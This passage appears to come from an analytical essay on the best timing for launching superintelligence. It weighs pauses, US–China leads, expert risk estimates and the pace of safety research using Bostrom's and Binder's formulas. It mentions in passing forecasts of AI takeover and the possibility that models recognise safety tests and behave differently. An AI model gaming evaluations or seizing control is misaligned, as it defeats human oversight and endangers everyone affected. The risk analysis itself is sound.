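An early pause uses up public patience, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much less likely it makes a later pause. In the worked example from the previous section, six months of research just after capability is reached lowers the risk almost ten times as much as six months just before. If the later pause would otherwise have a 50% chance of happening, the early pause does more harm than good if it lowers that chance by more than about seven percentage points.

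An early attempt could also make a later one easier, because governments would have had some practice and inspectors would have something to inspect. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might bring more money for safety research, but he worries that if people ignore the call and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to those who made it. Experience since 2023 is mildly reassuring. In March of that year, an open letter with over 30,000 signatories asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but companies carried on. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless find that expert statements, government actions and opinion surveys point to growing concern about AI. That concern might have grown faster without the letter, but the failed call did not end the debate.

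The opposite worry is that a pause becomes permanent. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing the launch to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer. A pause could become permanent even if nobody changed their mind, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer a launch several decades away, and by then their successors would also want to wait decades.

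Grace doubts that a pause would become permanent. A pause could also expire automatically unless governments voted to renew it. Bostrom himself thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and that the danger is greater with a single dominant developer or a global authority. A pause is unlikely to both leak badly and become permanent, because work that can easily continue elsewhere is hard to stop forever.

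### How much lead there is to use

Leads between US companies are rarely longer than a few months, and Bostrom writes that it is unclear which company is ahead.

The United States has a longer lead over China, although estimates differ. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. By contrast, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a performance gap of only 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index.

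These figures may be compatible, because one measures scores and the others measure time. When the best models improve slowly on a test, a small difference in scores can represent many months. The estimated gap in time also depends on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing a model with the next one above or below it will overstate or understate the gap. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trends. CAISI's comparison also covers only publicly released models, so it gives little information about who is ahead inside the companies.

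The worked example gives some idea of how much pausing for the length of these leads could reduce launch risk, which is 29.5% when the system first exists. The table shows the reduction for pauses of different lengths, both with the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects and with steady progress of 10% a year.

| Length of pause | What could make it possible | Risk with a burst | Risk with steady progress |
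|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One company's lead | 17% | 29% |
| 7 months | The average US lead over China | 13% | 28% |
| 14 months | The largest US lead since 2023 | 9% | 26% |
| 8 years | An international agreement | 5% | 13% |

Even one company's lead is very valuable if there is a burst, but otherwise no current lead would make much difference.

The lead could change before then. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, model how better technology, wider use and more computing power could reinforce one another until a temporary lead becomes lasting. A developer also cannot safely plan to pause for the whole of its lead, because it would end the pause level with its rival, which is when the race models predict the greatest temptation to cut safety.

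### Who does the delaying

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone. This needs no new laws or inspectors, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well. However, companies in the closest races have the least time to spare for a pause, and they also face the strongest pressure to cut back on safety.

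A national moratorium would stop companies in the same country from overtaking one another. In the United States, it could extend a lead of a few months to about seven months. But it might exempt the military or impose rules that add paperwork without reducing risk. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks a rule allowing launches that meet a safety standard would be better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that governments could define the standard precisely enough.

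Only an international agreement could provide a pause of several years without giving up the lead. Without strict enforcement, work might continue in secret or in countries that refused to sign, and accusations of cheating could cause a conflict. Strict enforcement would leave nowhere to continue the work, making the pause more likely to become permanent. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) studies pacts in which the side that is behind gives up a dangerous technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. When the rewards for winning are high, these pacts prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

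In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. Bostrom suggests a more modest agreement, in which both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres are idle. In the worked example with a burst, a joint pause of 15 months would bring most of the benefit, and extending it to eight years would lower launch risk by less than four further percentage points. If Bostrom is right about the burst, the two governments could therefore get most of the benefit without committing to a long pause.

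## Current estimates and what the models make of them

Binder's formula gives the launch time that maximises humanity's chance of survival, and Bostrom's gives the one that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. Both need estimates of today's launch risk, the yearly danger during the wait, and how fast safety research lowers launch risk. Estimates of launch risk are mostly opinions. Good data on the danger during the wait exist only for natural disasters and ordinary deaths, and nobody has measured the rate of safety progress.

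### Launch risk

The best-known estimate comes from a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and objects to how the question was framed. The survey team warns in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

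The wording of survey questions seems to affect the answers. In the 2022 survey, the median was 5% for catastrophe from AI in general but 10% for catastrophe from a failure to control AI, although the narrower danger cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the median was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so small differences between the groups may explain the gap. People seem to express less alarm when the questions are open-ended. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, describes a University College London survey that used such questions. The 3% in its title is compatible with the earlier survey, because someone who doesn't mention extinction unprompted may still answer 5% when asked for a probability.

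People who work on these dangers give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their median was 25%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Many of them presumably chose this work because they already thought the risk was high. In an earlier forecasting tournament for specialists and skilled forecasters, excluding the few who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

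None of these figures is p0, the risk of launching superintelligence today. An estimate of the danger by 2100 allows for the chance that nobody launches superintelligence by then, and for safety work done before a launch. Suppose someone puts the danger from AI at 25% because they expect a launch in five years and think the risk will fall by 10% a year until then. Their estimate for a launch today should be about 42%.

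Forecasts of an AI takeover also need converting, because a takeover might not kill everyone. One safety researcher puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with an estimate that it would kill, on average, half of the people alive at the time. If permanently losing control counts as an existential catastrophe, the figure to use in Binder's formula is 35%. The figure for Bostrom's formula depends on what happens to the survivors. It is about 18% if they receive the same life-extending medicine that a successful launch would bring. It is almost 35% if they live out ordinary lives, because the 40 years they would have left are few compared with the 1,400 they would have with the medicine.

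Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a takeover possible within six to twelve months. Existing models appear much less dangerous. The evaluation organisation METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The low risk from those models is also weak evidence about the risk from a far more capable successor.

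### The danger during the wait

Natural disasters are the best-understood part of the background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, based on very long records of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically survive.

Stern's 0.1% a year is about 900 times higher and has much less evidence behind it. His 2006 review of the economics of climate change used it as a discount rate to allow for the possibility that later generations would not exist. He did not get the figure by adding up separate estimates for pandemics, wars and other dangers, so AI's share cannot be subtracted from it.

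In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. If AI and the other dangers are independent, the others together pose a 7.4% risk over the century, or about 0.08% a year. Almost all of this comes from human activity, including engineered pandemics, which he put at about one in 30.

Using Ord's total instead would count AI twice, once as launch risk and once as a danger of waiting, and would put the hazard at 0.18% a year. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this mistake would shorten Binder's best wait from 31 years to 23.

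However, some AI risk belongs in the background hazard, because a pause would prolong the danger from existing systems. If these systems become good enough at biology, the hazard could be well above 0.08%, though there is no reliable estimate of how much higher.

Bostrom's formula uses people's ordinary death rate in place of this hazard. Demographers know that rate well. It is now about 0.8% a year worldwide, whereas his basic model uses 2.5%.

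### The rate of safety progress

The rate of 10% a year in most of the examples so far is an assumption. To measure the rate, researchers would have to estimate the risk of launching the same superintelligent system on two different dates, and they cannot estimate that risk for even one date.

Safety tests on existing models provide only indirect evidence about launch risk. If a developer's new model broke important rules in 3% of tests, compared with 30% for the previous year's model, that would be progress, but it would not show that launch risk had fallen by 90%. The new model might have recognised the tests, and a superintelligence might fail in ways that a weaker system cannot.

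Observers can also easily confuse progress in safety with changes in the models themselves. Suppose better methods reduce the danger from any given system by 30% a year, but without them each year's best system would be 50% more dangerous than the last. The danger from the newest systems would then rise by 5% a year. Anyone who watched only those systems would conclude that safety was getting worse, although the risk of launching a system of fixed ability was falling by 30% a year. Conversely, people may overestimate progress in safety when developers improve a model's behaviour on familiar tasks and nobody has tested it on harder ones.

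Specialists disagree even about the present state of the field. At the February meeting, some participants thought alignment could be solvable and developers had corrected much of the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their best researchers.

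AI could speed up safety research. If it doubled the pace, launch risk that had been falling by 10% a year would fall by 19% a year. But evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps most with work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, so AI may speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe. Better models could close this gap, and safety researchers also do plenty of programming, which AI could help with.

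### When superintelligence could arrive

Several forecasters moved their dates much closer in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

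This estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and at only 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But other measurements suggest rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at the work involved in AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. In METR's original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

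Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, by naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

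These forecasts have changed direction before. *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The following month, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group's new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. By April the dates were moving earlier again. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November dates rest on stronger evidence than the earlier ones, but a plan that works only if they are right would be fragile.

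### From better research to longer lives

People would receive the benefits of superintelligence some time after it is developed. Many AI executives predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, and Forethought's estimate, described earlier, is similar at less than ten years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how soon society changes. Two of them made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

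Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They do not treat this delay as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work faster.

The time AI could save depends on more than the speed of research. Suppose a century of medical progress consists of ten advances, one after another, each taking five years of research and five years of trials and construction. If AI makes research ten times faster and nothing else changes, that progress takes 55 years, a saving of 45. Even instant research would reduce it only to 50. If research is ten times faster and reforms halve the time for trials and construction, it takes 30 years. If AI also makes half of the advances unnecessary, it takes 15, a saving of 85.

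Trials can go much faster when governments treat them as urgent. Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency authorisation in less than a year. Trials of treatments for ageing may be harder to speed up, because the most direct test of whether a treatment lengthens lives is to follow people for many years. Reliable early signs of slower ageing would help, but regulators would first need good evidence that those signs predict longer lives. New laboratories, factories and power stations also take time to build.

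Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. If they instead stay the same for another twenty years, the best wait before launch goes from 9.4 years to 9.5, given a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The wait hardly changes because the twenty years follow the launch whenever it happens, and people who live through them can still expect to live for 1,400 more.

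The lag matters far more to people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it lowers the cutoff from 15% to 7% and lengthens the best wait from 11 years to more than 18. Anyone who discounts at that rate and agrees with Kapoor and colleagues about the obstacles should be much more patient than Bostrom's results suggest.

Faster trials would have two opposing effects on the best launch date. They would bring the medical benefits of superintelligence sooner, which is a reason for impatient people to launch earlier. They would also bring ordinary medical advances sooner, which would make people less likely to die during the wait and so favor a later launch.

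### What the two formulas recommend

The table applies both formulas to these estimates. The rows for humanity's survival use three background hazards: the risk from nature alone, Stern's 0.1%, and 0.5% for a world that other technologies have made more dangerous. Ord's 0.08% would give nearly the same results as Stern's figure. The rows for life expectancy use the actual death rate of 0.8% and Bostrom's 2.5%, with no discounting and no medical lag.

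| What counts | Yearly hazard | Yearly fall in launch risk | Cutoff | Best wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.002% | 150 years | 177 years | 195 years |
| | | 10% | 0.001% | 80 years | 93 years | 102 years |
| | | 30% | 0.0003% | 27 years | 31 years | 34 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 5% | 1.9% | 19 years | 46 years | 64 years |
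| | | 10% | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| | | 30% | 0.3% | 8 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.5% | 5% | 8.9% | none | 16 years | 34 years |
| | | 10% | 4.5% | 11 months | 14 years | 23 years |
| | | 30% | 1.4% | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Life expectancy | 0.8% | 5% | 12% | none | 9 years | 27 years |
| | | 10% | 6.4% | none | 11 years | 19 years |
| | | 30% | 2.0% | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
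| Life expectancy | 2.5% | 5% | 32% | none | none | 9 years |
| | | 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years |
| | | 30% | 6.4% | none | 3 years | 6 years |

The longest waits depend on the assumptions that humanity could eliminate every danger of its own making without superintelligence and that safety research would keep succeeding for a century or more, so they are better read as upper limits than as recommendations. The rows with a 30% yearly fall in launch risk are also optimistic, because safety research would have to go about 3.4 times as fast as in the 10% rows.

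If superintelligence becomes possible in 2028, most of these waits would require a deliberate pause. Two years of progress at 10% a year would lower a 20% launch risk only to 16%. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and accepts Stern's hazard, would then want to pause for about another 27 years. If the date is instead 2033, the February survey's median for AI that can do more than 90% of today's jobs, more of the wait would pass during ordinary development, but the same person would still want to pause for about two decades.

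### Facts, values and the price of a mistake

Which input matters most depends on whose interests count. If the goal is humanity's survival, the best wait before launch is 29 years, assuming a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Changing the launch risk to 5% or 50% changes the wait to 16 or 38 years, and raising the hazard to 0.5% shortens it to 14. The rate of safety progress has a larger effect, with rates of 5% and 30% giving waits of 46 and 12 years. Only the assumption that nearly all human-made danger could disappear without superintelligence makes a bigger difference, lengthening the wait to 93 years.

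In Bostrom's basic model, today's launch risk matters more than the rate of progress. At a 5% risk, people should launch immediately at any of the three rates. At 50%, they should wait six to nine years.

Misjudging the rate of safety progress may do little harm, even when it changes the best launch date by decades. Suppose people choose the 29-year wait because they expect launch risk to fall by 10% a year. If it actually falls by 5%, humanity's chance of success is about one percentage point lower than it would have been with the best wait. If it falls by 30%, they wait too long, which lowers the chance of success by about one and a half points. They could do better by changing the date as they learned how fast the risk was falling.

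These disagreements, like those over clinical trials and when superintelligence will arrive, are about facts. Better evidence could narrow them, though some of it may come too late to help. Evidence cannot settle whether possible future people count as much as those alive today, or how much less a benefit matters if it comes later. Disputes about launch risk can also hide a disagreement about values. Two people who expect the same AI takeover may give different risk figures because only one of them considers a comfortable life without control over the future a catastrophe.

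In the basic model, the choice between the two moral views matters much more than a mistake about safety progress. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, launching after eight months is best for people now alive and gives humanity an 81% chance of success. Waiting 29 years raises that chance to 96% but lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,120 years to 690.

With the actual death rate of 0.8%, the conflict is much smaller. The best wait for people alive today is 11 years, and extending it to 29 years lowers their life expectancy by only about 7%. The true loss is probably between these results, because death rates will rise as people age. A calculation using each age group's real death rates could show how much of the apparent conflict between present and future people comes from Bostrom's simplification.
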